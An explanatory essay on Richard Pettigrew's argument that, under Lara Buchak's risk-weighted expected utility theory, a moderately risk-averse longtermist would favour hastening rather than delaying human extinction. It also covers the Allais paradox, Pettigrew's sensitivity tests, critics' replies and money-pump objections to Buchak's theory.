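# Richard Pettigrew's use of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory in longtermist ethics

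## Expected utility, risk-weighted expected utility and longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity or sentient life and to make it go well. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), define it more cautiously, as the view that improving the long-term future is one key moral priority. The usual argument for longtermism relies on expected utility, the orthodox rule for choosing under uncertainty. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argued that rationality does not require people to follow this rule. On her view, a rational person may give worse possible outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them, and she developed risk-weighted expected utility as a rule for such people.

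The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replaced the orthodox decision rule in the argument for longtermism with Buchak's. He found that a moderately risk-averse person should then prefer hastening human extinction to delaying it. He does not recommend this conclusion, which seems wrong to him, but offers it as a challenge to longtermism. He first set out the argument in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), and *The Monist* published a revised version under the same title in 2024.

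### The expected-value argument

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 10^24 or more. Their most cautious figure is 10^14, which corresponds to ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. Some things that people can do now would make extinction slightly less likely, and even on the cautious figure, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives in expectation. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, spending $100 on pandemic preparedness would add some 200 million future lives if the expected number is 10^24, but only 0.02 on the cautious figure, slightly less than bednets. Spending $100 on the safety of advanced AI would still add 100 lives on the cautious figure, though they concede that no hard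 quantitative evidence guides this estimate. If one ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value, then, the money should go towards improving the long-term future.

This reasoning combines an axiology, which is an account of how good each possible outcome is, with a rule for choosing between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The axiology is total welfare, the sum of how well everyone's life goes. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected value. Greaves and MacAskill list these as separate assumptions, and neither entails the other. Pettigrew argues that consequentialism, the view that the rightness of actions depends on the goodness of outcomes, sets the ends of moral action but leaves open how to choose the means when nobody knows which action will turn out best. Decision theory addresses that choice, and expected utility has had serious critics there since the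 middle of the twentieth century. Pettigrew can therefore accept the longtermist's whole axiology and dispute only the rule.

Greaves and MacAskill thought that risk aversion seemed to strengthen their case, since preventing extinction reduces a catastrophic risk. They treated the difference between Buchak's account of risk aversion and the standard one as unimportant for their purposes. Pettigrew's result depends on another catastrophe, a long and miserable future, which would be worse than extinction.

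### How the two rules weigh outcomes

Take an option with three possible outcomes and rank them from worst to best. Their utilities, the numbers that measure how good they are, are u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, and their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃. In Pettigrew's argument the axiology supplies the utilities. Expected utility (EU) is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃

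Buchak's rule needs one more ingredient, a risk function R, which represents the chooser's attitude to risk. It is a continuous, strictly increasing function from probabilities to numbers between 0 and 1, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is then:

REU = [R(1) − R(p₂ + p₃)]u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)]u₂ + R(p₃)u₃

Pettigrew derives the weights from EU in one step. The probability of the middle outcome equals the probability of doing at least that well, p₂ + p₃, minus the probability of doing better, p₃. Applying R to both probabilities before subtracting gives the middle outcome its weight of R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃). The worst outcome gets R(1) − R(p₂ + p₃), because the chooser is certain to do at least that well and has a probability of p₂ + p₃ of doing better. The best outcome gets R(p₃), because no outcome is better. The weights still add up to 1, but an outcome's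 weight now depends on its rank as well as its probability.

Suppose each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. Under EU each gets a weight of 1/3. With R(x) = x² the worst gets 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9. This function is convex, meaning that its curve lies below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a person who has it is risk-averse (Buchak's own word is "risk-avoidant"). A concave function, such as the square root of x, lies above the line and shifts weight towards the best outcomes, so the person is risk-inclined. If R(x) = x, the weights equal the probabilities and REU is the same as EU. Pettigrew works with the family R(x) = x^k, in which k above 1 means risk aversion and a higher k means more of it. Buchak's framework can also represent the extreme case of maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome alone, if R is allowed to jump.

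There is another way to write the same sum, and for many readers it is the easier one. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed. Add the gain from the worst outcome to the next, weighted by R of the probability of getting at least that gain, and go on up the ranking:

REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

Pettigrew rearranged EU in the same way, with plain probabilities as the weights, in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014). The form extends to any number of outcomes, and an example in Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) has four. Someone can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up, which has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). The start-up's EU is 4.01, so an EU maximiser narrowly prefers it. For a risk-averse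 person with R(x) = x², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or 3.10, so they clearly prefer the stable job. A risk-inclined person with R(x) = √x values the start-up at 4.88.

The economist John Quiggin weighted outcomes by rank before Buchak did, in a theory called anticipated utility, published in 1982. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak suggests thinking of REU as the "subjective" version of Quiggin's theory. Quiggin takes the probabilities as given, while Buchak starts from the chooser's own degrees of belief. She keeps these separate from the weights, so two people with the same beliefs can still weigh the outcomes differently.

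### Sheila's choice

In the 2024 paper, Pettigrew introduces Sheila, a utilitarian who cares about total happiness and has some money to donate. One option will certainly lead to 49 additional people living happy lives after her death. The other has a 50% chance of leading to 100 such lives and a 50% chance of leading to none. If each happy life counts as one unit of utility, the gamble has an EU of 50 and the safe option has an EU of 49, so an EU maximiser must choose the gamble.

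Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for Sheila to take the 49. If her risk function is R(x) = x^k with k = 1.5, then R(1/2) is about 0.354 and the gamble is worth only about 35 lives to her. Any k above roughly 1.03 would be enough for her to prefer the 49. A k of 1.5 is not extreme. It makes an 80% chance of saving 100 lives as good as saving about 72 for certain, and a 10% chance as good as saving about 3.

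In the 2022 version, Sheila was a birdwatcher choosing between nature reserves, and the outcomes involved new species instead of lives. The later case fits the argument better because a longtermist's gamble is also over other people's lives. It also sets those lives after Sheila's death, so her choice cannot be explained as a way to avoid the regret of seeing the gamble fail.

Economists have long explained choices like hers differently, by diminishing marginal utility, which means that extra units of a good matter less the more of it one already has. Buchak separates this from risk aversion in her own sense with an example of two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather guarantee himself $50 than risk getting nothing.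 Under EU, both must have a utility function that flattens out as the money rises. Under REU, Alice's utility function is curved, while Bob's is straight and his risk function is curved.

Treating the two as the same has strange results even for money. Buchak cites a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that an EU maximiser who would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse a toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone who turns down the small bet would turn down every version of the large one. In Sheila's case, the flattening explanation also contradicts her axiology, because for a total utilitarian the hundredth happy life adds as much good as the first.

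### Why an attitude to risk might be rational

People could have Bob's attitude without being rational to have it, so Buchak argues separately that it is rational. She starts from the purpose of decision theory, which is to describe how someone takes effective means to their ends. Such a person must decide how much they value each end, which their utilities record, and judge how likely each action is to bring each end about, which their probabilities record. Buchak argues that to reach a decision they must also settle how much risk of a worse outcome to accept for a chance of a better one, as when they choose between a fairly good thing for certain and a chance of something much better.

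Under expected utility (EU) theory, everyone should judge an option by the probability-weighted average of its utilities. Buchak objects that this is one approach among several and needs its own defence. Two people may want money equally and agree on every probability, yet one may think a long shot at a fortune is the better way to pursue that aim, while the other prefers a high chance of a moderate sum. Neither has misjudged the odds or mistaken what they want.

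This is why Buchak counts the attitude to risk as a third attitude, beside belief and desire. It is a judgment about how to pursue one's ends. A risk-averse person need not believe that things are likely to go badly, or desire safety as one more good to add to the outcomes. Writing for a general audience in *Featured Philosop-her*, Buchak describes the attitude as a balance between prudence and venturesomeness. Her example is a musician with a 10% chance of success, where success is worth 21, failure 0 and an ordinary career 1. Attempting the musical career has an expected utility of 2.1. But it is worth only 0.21 to someone who gives the best tenth of the possibilities a hundredth of the total weight, and that person reasonably stays in the ordinary job.

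Buchak uses a representation theorem to answer the suspicion that R is only a device for fitting awkward choices. The theorem shows that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, which are weaker than those behind EU, only one set of probabilities and one risk function can fit those preferences. The preferences also settle the utilities, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. We can therefore distinguish Bob from Alice using a rich enough set of their preferences, but not from their choice of the $50 alone.

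### The Allais pattern and the sure-thing principle

Sheila's choice alone cannot refute EU, because a defender can always say that choosing the 49 lives shows she does not value 100 lives more than twice as much as 49. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that this reply cannot explain. In a version with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, one of 100 lottery tickets is drawn at random, and there are two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D. The last column uses R(x) = x².

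| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | EU | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of 1, 10% chance of 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The REU maximiser takes the certainty in the first choice and the long shot in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most people choose the same way when the prizes are nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

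With the utilities in the table, an EU maximiser would choose B and D. No other utilities would make an EU maximiser prefer both A to B and D to C. Let n, m and h be the utilities of nothing, the middle prize and the high prize. Preferring A to B requires m > 0.89m + 0.10h + 0.01n, which simplifies to 0.11m > 0.10h + 0.01n. Preferring D to C requires 0.10h + 0.90n > 0.11m + 0.89n, which simplifies to 0.10h + 0.01n > 0.11m, and this contradicts the first inequality.

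An REU maximiser can have the Allais preferences because the weight of a one-point change in probability depends on where it occurs. With R(x) = x², moving from a 99% chance of winning something to certainty adds 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 of weight, about twice the change in probability. Moving from a 10% chance to an 11% chance adds 0.0021, about a fifth of the change. A convex risk function doesn't guarantee the Allais pattern, which also depends on the utilities. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the pattern appears under R(x) = x² when the high prize has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of the middle one. With R(x) = x^1.5 the range shrinks to between about 1.15 and 1.47, and someone with that function would choose B over A in the table.

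The pattern breaks the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of his version of EU theory. The principle requires that a preference between two options not depend on what happens in states where both give the same outcome. In the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Anyone who follows the principle will therefore ignore tickets 12 to 100 and must choose either both A and C or both B and D.

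Defenders of EU can call the Allais preferences irrational, however common they are. Alternatively, as Briggs explains in a 2015 review of *Risk and Rationality*, they can redescribe the outcomes. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so perhaps it is a worse outcome than ending up with nothing after a long shot, in which case the two choices no longer involve the same prizes. But if decision theorists may split outcomes freely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theory may rule out nothing. Buchak instead holds that what happens on tickets 12 to 100 can properly matter, because it determines whether ticket 1 removes a certainty or only slightly reduces a small chance. She gives up the sure-thing principle as a requirement of rationality, which creates problems when choices are made in sequence.

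## Pettigrew's challenge to longtermism from risk aversion

To get from Buchak's rule to a conclusion about extinction, Pettigrew needs a view of how decision theory bears on ethics and a model of what a donation can achieve. In the August 2022 version of his paper, Pettigrew lists four premises:

- P1: The morally correct choice for someone is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given certain attitudes of their own and others that morality sets.
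- P2: The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility theory.
- P3: In ethics, people should apply that theory using their own probabilities and their own attitude to risk, provided these are rational and reasonable, but with utilities that measure moral goodness.
- P4: Given our present evidence and place in history, a moderately risk-averse person maximises REU by donating to the Quiet End Foundation, an imaginary charity that makes extinction more likely. Doing nothing has a lower REU, and so does donating to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction less likely.

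Pettigrew concludes that anyone who is even mildly risk-averse morally ought to donate to the Quiet End Foundation. The published version contains the same argument without numbered premises.

Longtermists who rely on expected value already accept something like P1. Pettigrew explains in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), a January draft of the same paper, that they replace donors' utilities but let them keep their own probabilities, so that moral choice becomes rational choice with impartial aims. P3 also lets donors keep their own attitudes to risk. Someone could accept Buchak's theory for private decisions and still deny P3 because they think morality fixes one attitude to risk for everybody. Pettigrew's second argument uses the attitudes of the people affected. P2 is disputed within decision theory, and P4 depends on numbers.

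### Three options and four futures

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can give a substantial sum to either of two charities or keep it. He reduces the future to four possibilities. In the long happy future, humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time, and their lives are full of extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment. The long miserable future has the same population and length, but nearly everyone suffers unremittingly, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. In the third, people live mediocre lives and humanity dies out within a century. The middling future covers everything else, including a billion years of mediocre lives and a shorter but happier future.

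Pettigrew's unit of utility is one year of human life at the highest level of pleasure. The long happy future contains 10^19 such years. He assigns extinction 10^4 units and the middling future 10^11, equivalent to a decade at that level for ten billion people. He assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so he assigns the miserable future −10^19.

Pettigrew puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 100, of the long happy future at 1 in 100,000 and of the long miserable future at 1 in 10 million. The remaining 99% or so goes to the middling future. He grants longtermists that a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one because they expect the rise in average human well-being over the past thousand years to continue.

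Each charity changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. (Both versions have "one in ten thousand" in the prose, but the formulas use 10^-5.) The probabilities of the other three outcomes then grow or shrink in proportion. A donation to the Happy Future Fund multiplies each of them by about 1.00001, so it makes the miserable future slightly more likely too.

The table gives the result for a donation to the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew reports only the ranking under REU, and the amounts in the last column follow from his formulas.

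| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 | Change in EU (millions) | Change in REU (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-8 | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling | 10^11 | 0.99 | 0.985 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Extinction | 10^4 | 0.01 | 0.015 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | | | | +1,001 | −8.9 |

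Under EU, the donation adds about a billion units. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add about seven thousand years of life at a lower level of well-being. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about a billion units.

With R(x) = x^1.5, the signs switch, so the Happy Future Fund lowers REU by about 8.9 million units and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much. Most of the reversal comes from the weight on the happy future, which falls to about a three-hundredth of its probability, while the weight on the miserable future rises by only half. Someone with this function must therefore give very little weight to remote chances of something wonderful, but need not be terrified of remote disasters.

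The order switches when k is about 1.41. At that value, a coin toss that saves either 100 lives or none is worth about as much as saving 38 lives for certain. "Moderately" in P4 is therefore fair, but "mildly" in the conclusion is too strong. Sheila, who chose to save 49 lives for certain over such a toss, could have a k of 1.1, in which case she should still give to the Happy Future Fund.

### Pettigrew's tests

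Pettigrew knows that his numbers are speculative, so he varies them to see whether the ranking holds, starting with what counts as good. Counting animals or artificial minds as well as humans makes no difference if it multiplies all the utilities by the same factor. If it scales up the utilities of every future except extinction, the Quiet End Foundation's lead grows. He adds that the average welfare of livestock has plummeted while their numbers have soared, so the historical trend may give little reason for hope about their future.

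Goods that exist only in a happy future are a bigger problem for his result. Art and science may have value beyond the pleasure people take in them, and a miserable future may contain nothing correspondingly bad. In the published version, Pettigrew finds that the Quiet End Foundation still comes out ahead unless such goods multiply the happy future's utility by more than about 2.5 at k = 1.5, or about 8.5 at k = 1.6. Direct calculation from his model gives slightly higher limits, 2.9 and 9.

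One objection is that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, whatever their lives are like. That would make the miserable future less bad, and enough of this value would make the Happy Future Fund the better choice. Pettigrew replies that such beings matter because of what they can do, such as creating things and caring for one another, and that in the miserable future they never do it. Another objection is that people want humanity to continue. Pettigrew answers that they want it to continue in a way that is good on balance, so a miserable future would thwart their wishes. In the August version, he says the same of any duty to past generations, who made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would go on.

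The assumption that pain and pleasure are equal in range also matters. In a footnote to the January draft, Pettigrew notes that if the worst misery is more bad than the greatest happiness is good, even EU might favour the Quiet End Foundation. With the August probabilities, the miserable future would have to be about a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good for EU to do so.

Next, Pettigrew varies the chance of extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 6 for the coming century, and forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at 1 in 50 when Pettigrew was writing. Pettigrew finds that for any k of at least 1.5, changing this number does not alter the ranking. This is to be expected if the other three probabilities shrink together as extinction becomes more likely, because the happy future's weight then falls faster than the miserable future's. Changing the size of a donation's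 effect does not alter the ranking either, since for small effects it multiplies the gains and losses by the same factor.

The ranking is less secure if donations also improve the quality of the future. Pettigrew supposes that either charity could spend part of a donation on this, which would in effect double the chance of the long happy future and divide the chance of the miserable one by a number n. At k = 1.5, a small n is enough for the Happy Future Fund to rank higher. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still ranks higher when n is 9. These effects are very large for a donation that changes the chance of extinction by only 1 in 100,000.

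In the published version, Pettigrew also responds to the objection that nobody can assign precise probabilities to such futures. One alternative is to represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probability functions. Theorists disagree about how to choose with such a set, but they agree that one option is better than another if it ranks higher under every function in the set. Pettigrew argues that the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher under a wide range of probability functions, so it is also the better option under any set drawn from that range.

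### Probabilities outside the tests

None of these tests makes both the long happy and the long miserable future much more likely while keeping one a hundred times as likely as the other. The following calculation uses Pettigrew's model but is not his. Let p be the probability of the happy future and s that of the miserable one, leaving out the middling future for now. Their weights are p^k and roughly k × s. A donation changes both probabilities by the same small proportion, d, so the weights change by about k × d × p^k and k × d × s. Since the two utilities are equal and opposite, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher only if s is greater than p^k.

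With Pettigrew's probabilities and k = 1.5, s is 10^-7 and p^k is about 3.2 × 10^-8, so the condition holds. Suppose instead that the happy future has a probability of 1 in 100 and the miserable one 1 in 10,000. The ratio between the two probabilities is unchanged, but p^k is now 1 in 1,000, ten times s, and the Happy Future Fund wins easily. Only a k above 2 would restore the reversal. Giving a long and happy future a 1% chance is not wildly optimistic. If someone's set of probability functions includes this one, the set no longer has the unanimity that Pettigrew's answer about imprecise probabilities relies on.

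Making both futures rarer also removes the reversal, because the middling future then begins to affect the result. If the ratio stays at 100 and k at 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first only when the miserable future's probability is between about 1 in 90 million and 1 in a million. Pettigrew's 1 in 10 million is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

A reader raised part of this problem when Pettigrew posted the August paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *longtermism risk and extinction*. The reader doubted that people would go on living in such misery, and asked what would happen if the miserable future were a thousand to a million times less likely. Pettigrew replied that people often go on living out of hope, attachment to others or instinct. He conceded that the result was "reasonably sensitive" to this probability, but added that greater risk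 aversion would compensate for a lower probability.

In his model, that compensation soon requires extreme risk aversion. If the miserable future is ten times less likely than he assumed and the happy one is equally likely as before, a k of about 1.95 is enough to make the Quiet End Foundation the better choice. If the miserable future is a thousand times less likely, k must exceed 450. To someone that risk-averse, a 99% chance of saving 100 lives would be worth no more than saving one life for certain. The middling future is so likely that the Quiet End Foundation loses more value by slightly reducing its probability than it gains by making the miserable future less likely.

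The value of the middling future is just as important, and Pettigrew does not vary it on its own. At k = 1.5 the reversal disappears if that future is worth more than about 7 × 10^11 units, which is equivalent to ten billion people each having seventy excellent years instead of ten. In the January draft he set the value at 10^13 and still got the reversal, but he assumed that a donation to the Quiet End Foundation took the same absolute amount of probability from each of the other three futures. This cut the miserable future's chance by a fifth and the happy future's by a fiftieth of one per cent. If the January values are combined with the proportional changes of the August version, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice at k = 1.5.

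P4 is therefore true on Pettigrew's chosen numbers and across the ranges he tested, but it is not a general result about moderately risk-averse people. His model does establish the weaker conclusion that a longtermist cannot assume risk aversion favours preventing extinction. Which way it points may depend on tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

### Reducing the risk of misery directly

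Even if P4's numbers are right, they compare only three options. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) suggest that a donor who fears a long miserable future would do better to work against things that might cause it, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. Suppose two projects reduce the probability of the miserable future equally. One moves that probability to extinction, and the other moves it to the middling and happy futures. The second is better whatever the donor's attitude to risk, because it replaces the same bad outcome with outcomes better than extinction. They add that the second project would probably be more feasible and could also help people alive today.

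Such a project could do as much good as the Quiet End Foundation while reducing the probability of the miserable future by less. In Pettigrew's model at k = 1.5, the Foundation loses part of what it gains by making misery less likely, because it also makes the happy and middling futures less likely. A charity that moved probability from the miserable future to the middling one would need to move only about three-fifths as much to do the same good. Pettigrew's test of spending on quality does not settle the matter, because he gives both charities the same improvement and so compares them only on extinction.

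Some threats of this kind may be hard to remove for good, and a defender of the argument could say that only extinction rules them out permanently. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that attempts to hasten extinction could themselves make a long miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's model excludes this by stipulating that the Quiet End Foundation works painlessly and always lowers the probability of the miserable future. If real efforts would raise it, a risk-averse donor has especially strong reason to avoid them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say in a note that extinction sooner might still be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but that there are others.

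Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also concede that Buchak's rule weakens one familiar reason for delay, that humanity might later be able to prevent disasters elsewhere in the cosmos. In their example, civilisation on two planets has a 70% chance of turning out wonderfully on both and a 30% chance of turning out terribly on both. Each planet is worth 100 if civilisation there turns out wonderfully, −100 if it turns out terribly, and 0 if it has no civilisation. With R(x) = x², the gamble on either planet has an REU of −2, which is worse than having no civilisation there. If humanity ends now, the other planet's gamble still goes ahead, so the REU is −2. If humanity waits, there is an even chance that it will be able to prevent civilisation there before ending its own. Waiting halves the chance of a terrible outcome on the other planet, yet its REU is −15.5, because adding a middle-ranked outcome,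 with nobody on either planet, takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. They find this puzzling, but leave open whether it is a weighty reason to reject the theory.

### Pettigrew's verdict

Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) contains an early sketch of the argument with three possible futures. It rejects the conclusion but leaves open where the argument fails. In the January 2022 draft, Pettigrew had not found a satisfying account of where the argument goes wrong, "though I remain hopeful that it does." He thought that changing the axiology to avoid the conclusion would be a little ad hoc, and out of keeping with effective altruists' usual willingness to follow a utilitarian calculation where it leads.

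By August Pettigrew had become more agnostic. He asked what the overall conclusion was and answered, "I confess, I don't know." He kept that answer in the published version and added, "I can't pinpoint where the argument itself goes astray." He suggests there, without confidence, that he may have reduced to absurdity a form of consequentialism that people often use to justify longtermism. He wants readers to think harder about how attitudes to risk should affect moral decisions, but not to redirect their donations or abandon longtermism because of the paper.

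## Whether risk-weighting is rational, and what that means for the argument

Pettigrew's argument depends on P2, the premise that REU is the correct theory of rational choice, but he once criticised REU himself. In two 2014 blog posts and an article, *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), he defended EU against Buchak. He accepted that the preferences her theory allows, including the Allais preferences, are rational, but rejected her account of how people should arrive at them.

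### Preferences and estimates

One of Pettigrew's arguments, in *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If someone wants only wine, and as much of it as possible, it would be irrational for them to prefer the bottle they estimate holds less. Likewise, he argues, someone who wants only utility should prefer the option whose utility they estimate to be higher. He also claims that their estimate of any quantity should be its expected value. Together, these two claims imply expected utility theory.

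A theorem supports the second claim. Here, the total error of a set of estimates is the sum of each one's squared distance from the truth. Probabilities count as estimates too, with a true value of 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If someone's estimates are not expected values, they are "dominated", meaning that some other set that does consist of expected values has a lower total error in every possible state.

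In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak illustrates the theorem with bets on a fair coin. She borrows Briggs's characters Eulalie, who maximises EU, and Rhoda, who maximises REU with R(x) = x².

| | Eulalie's estimate | Rhoda's estimate | Truth if heads | Truth if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 50 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 50 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| No bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
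| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total squared error, in either state | 5000.5 | 6250.5 | | |

If the coin lands heads, Eulalie is out by 50 on each bet, while Rhoda is out by 75 on one and 25 on the other. Squaring the errors penalises the large one heavily, so Rhoda does worse overall. The same is true if the coin lands tails.

Buchak points out that Rhoda does not choose a dominated option, since she declines to bet and neither bet does better in both states than declining. Rhoda would also reject the scoring, because she thinks it more important to be accurate about bad results than about good ones. More fundamentally, Buchak holds that the REU of an act measures how good the act is as a means to one's ends, compared with the alternatives, and does not estimate what the act will turn out to be worth. She concedes that her view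 has a drawback, because nobody can describe an REU maximiser as simply trying to estimate the values of acts accurately.

Buchak's argument is stronger here. Someone can estimate that a coin toss for 100 lives or none will produce 50 and still choose a certain 49. The wine example makes this choice look foolish because it leaves out risk. If the left-hand bottle is equally likely to hold 100 centilitres or none, and the right-hand bottle certainly holds 49, preferring the right-hand bottle no longer looks like a mistake.

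### Moving the attitude to risk into the utilities

In *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, Pettigrew tried to keep both expected utility theory and the preferences Buchak allows by assigning utility to an outcome together with the act that produced it. £50 from a safe option and £50 from a gamble can then differ in value. For example, an option might have a 30% chance of a utility of 3, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6. Under R(x) = x², the weights are 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16. Dividing each weight by its probability gives 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, and multiplying the utilities by these factors gives 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. The expected utility of the new numbers is 4.14, the same as the risk-weighted expected utility of the original ones.

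Pettigrew argued that people already value some outcomes this way. Someone may reasonably think a prisoner's death is worse if they shoot the prisoner themselves than if a firing squad does.

Buchak replies that the new utilities do not correspond to anything Rhoda values. In the example, the best outcome has the lowest new utility. The zero point of a utility scale is also arbitrary, so subtracting 3 from all the original utilities should make no difference. But the new utilities then become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst outcome has the lowest. Subtracting 5 instead gives −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best outcome has the highest. Rhoda's preferences between options stay the same throughout, but the supposed ranking of her outcomes changes each time.

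If Pettigrew had kept this view, his argument about extinction would have been harder to make. P3 replaces the donor's utilities with moral ones. If the donor's attitude to risk is part of those original utilities, P3 removes it too, and the donor goes back to maximising expected goodness. To prevent this, the axiology would have to make a long happy future worth less when it results from a gamble, and total utilitarianism doesn't do that.

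By January 2022 Pettigrew had changed his mind about expected utility (EU) theory. He wrote that the longtermist argument assumes EU is the correct theory, but "unfortunately it isn't". His examples were Allais's choices and Sheila the birdwatcher. Sheila cares only about pleasure, so it should not matter to her which option the pleasure came from, and the outcomes can't be redescribed to include that. Neither example counters the argument from estimates, which he had thought compatible with both sets of preferences.

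### Refusing free information

Choices made in sequence are a more serious problem for REU. In the Allais table, Rhoda prefers A, a certain 1, to B, which is worth 0.9901 to her. Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether the winning ticket is between 12 and 100. If it is, A and B both pay 1, so her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, B gives her a 10 in 11 chance of 2, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and she will choose it over A.

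Rhoda can foresee that accepting the information amounts to choosing B, while refusing it lets her keep A. She therefore refuses, even if the information comes with a bonus of 0.005, because B with the bonus is worth only 0.9951. Eulalie would never turn down free information that could only help her choose. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that Buchak has defended such refusals by arguing that information can mislead. Here it would lead Rhoda to gamble on B, and one time in eleven she would get nothing.

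If Rhoda approaches a series of choices naively, she acts on her present preference and ignores what she will want later. Briggs describes how a bookie could exploit this. If B pays 1.005 instead of 1 on tickets 12 to 100, Rhoda still picks A at first, since B is worth only 0.995 to her. The bookie then tells her whether the ticket is in that group. Either answer makes her prefer B, so she pays a small fee to switch to an option she could have had for nothing. Buchak agrees that choosing naively is irrational.

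A sophisticated Rhoda predicts her later preferences and refuses the information. Briggs objects that she could have accepted it, collected the bonus and still chosen A, for a total of 1.005 on every ticket. She has therefore followed a plan that is worse in every state than another plan she had the power to carry out.

Buchak answers that this plan was not open to Rhoda. Sophisticated choice makes sense if a person is a series of selves at different times, each of which makes its own decisions and can influence later selves only as it might influence other people, so that no single self can choose the whole plan. In some cases in game theory, two people each choose sensibly and both end up worse off than they could have been. The usual view is that this is unfortunate but neither person is irrational, and Buchak thinks the same of Rhoda's successive selves.

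If a person is instead a single agent who persists through time, Buchak thinks resolute choice is more natural. Rhoda then accepts the bonus, keeps to A and gets 1.005. Buchak does not decide between the two views of a person, but she admits that defenders of her theory cannot both accept sophisticated choice and hold that rationality applies to a person's choices over time taken together.

### A money pump that allows for foresight

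In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to show that neither defence works. He defends the independence axiom, a relative of the sure-thing principle. The axiom requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. The Allais preferences violate this axiom, and his money pump against them works even on someone who foresees every step.

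In an example using the numbers from the Allais table, Rhoda holds a prospect that gives her C, an 11% chance of 1, if a coin lands heads, and B if it lands tails. After the toss, someone will offer to exchange C for D, or B for A, for a fee of 0.002. She will accept either exchange, because she prefers D to C and A to B by more than the fee. But getting D on heads and A on tails gives her the same overall chances as her original prospect: 5% for 2, 50% for 1 and 45% for nothing. Before the toss, then, she can see that she will pay 0.002 without improving her overall chances. If someone offers to cancel the exchanges for 0.001, she will pay, even though she could have kept her original prospect for free by refusing every offer.

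Several of Gustafsson's assumptions are hard to dispute. He assumes that Rhoda reasons backwards from her later choices and that she will pay at least some tiny amount for an option she prefers. He also assumes that she prefers a prospect to the same prospect with a fee taken off every outcome, and notes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle than this. His argument for the full independence axiom also requires complete and transitive preferences, but his money pump against the Allais preferences does not.

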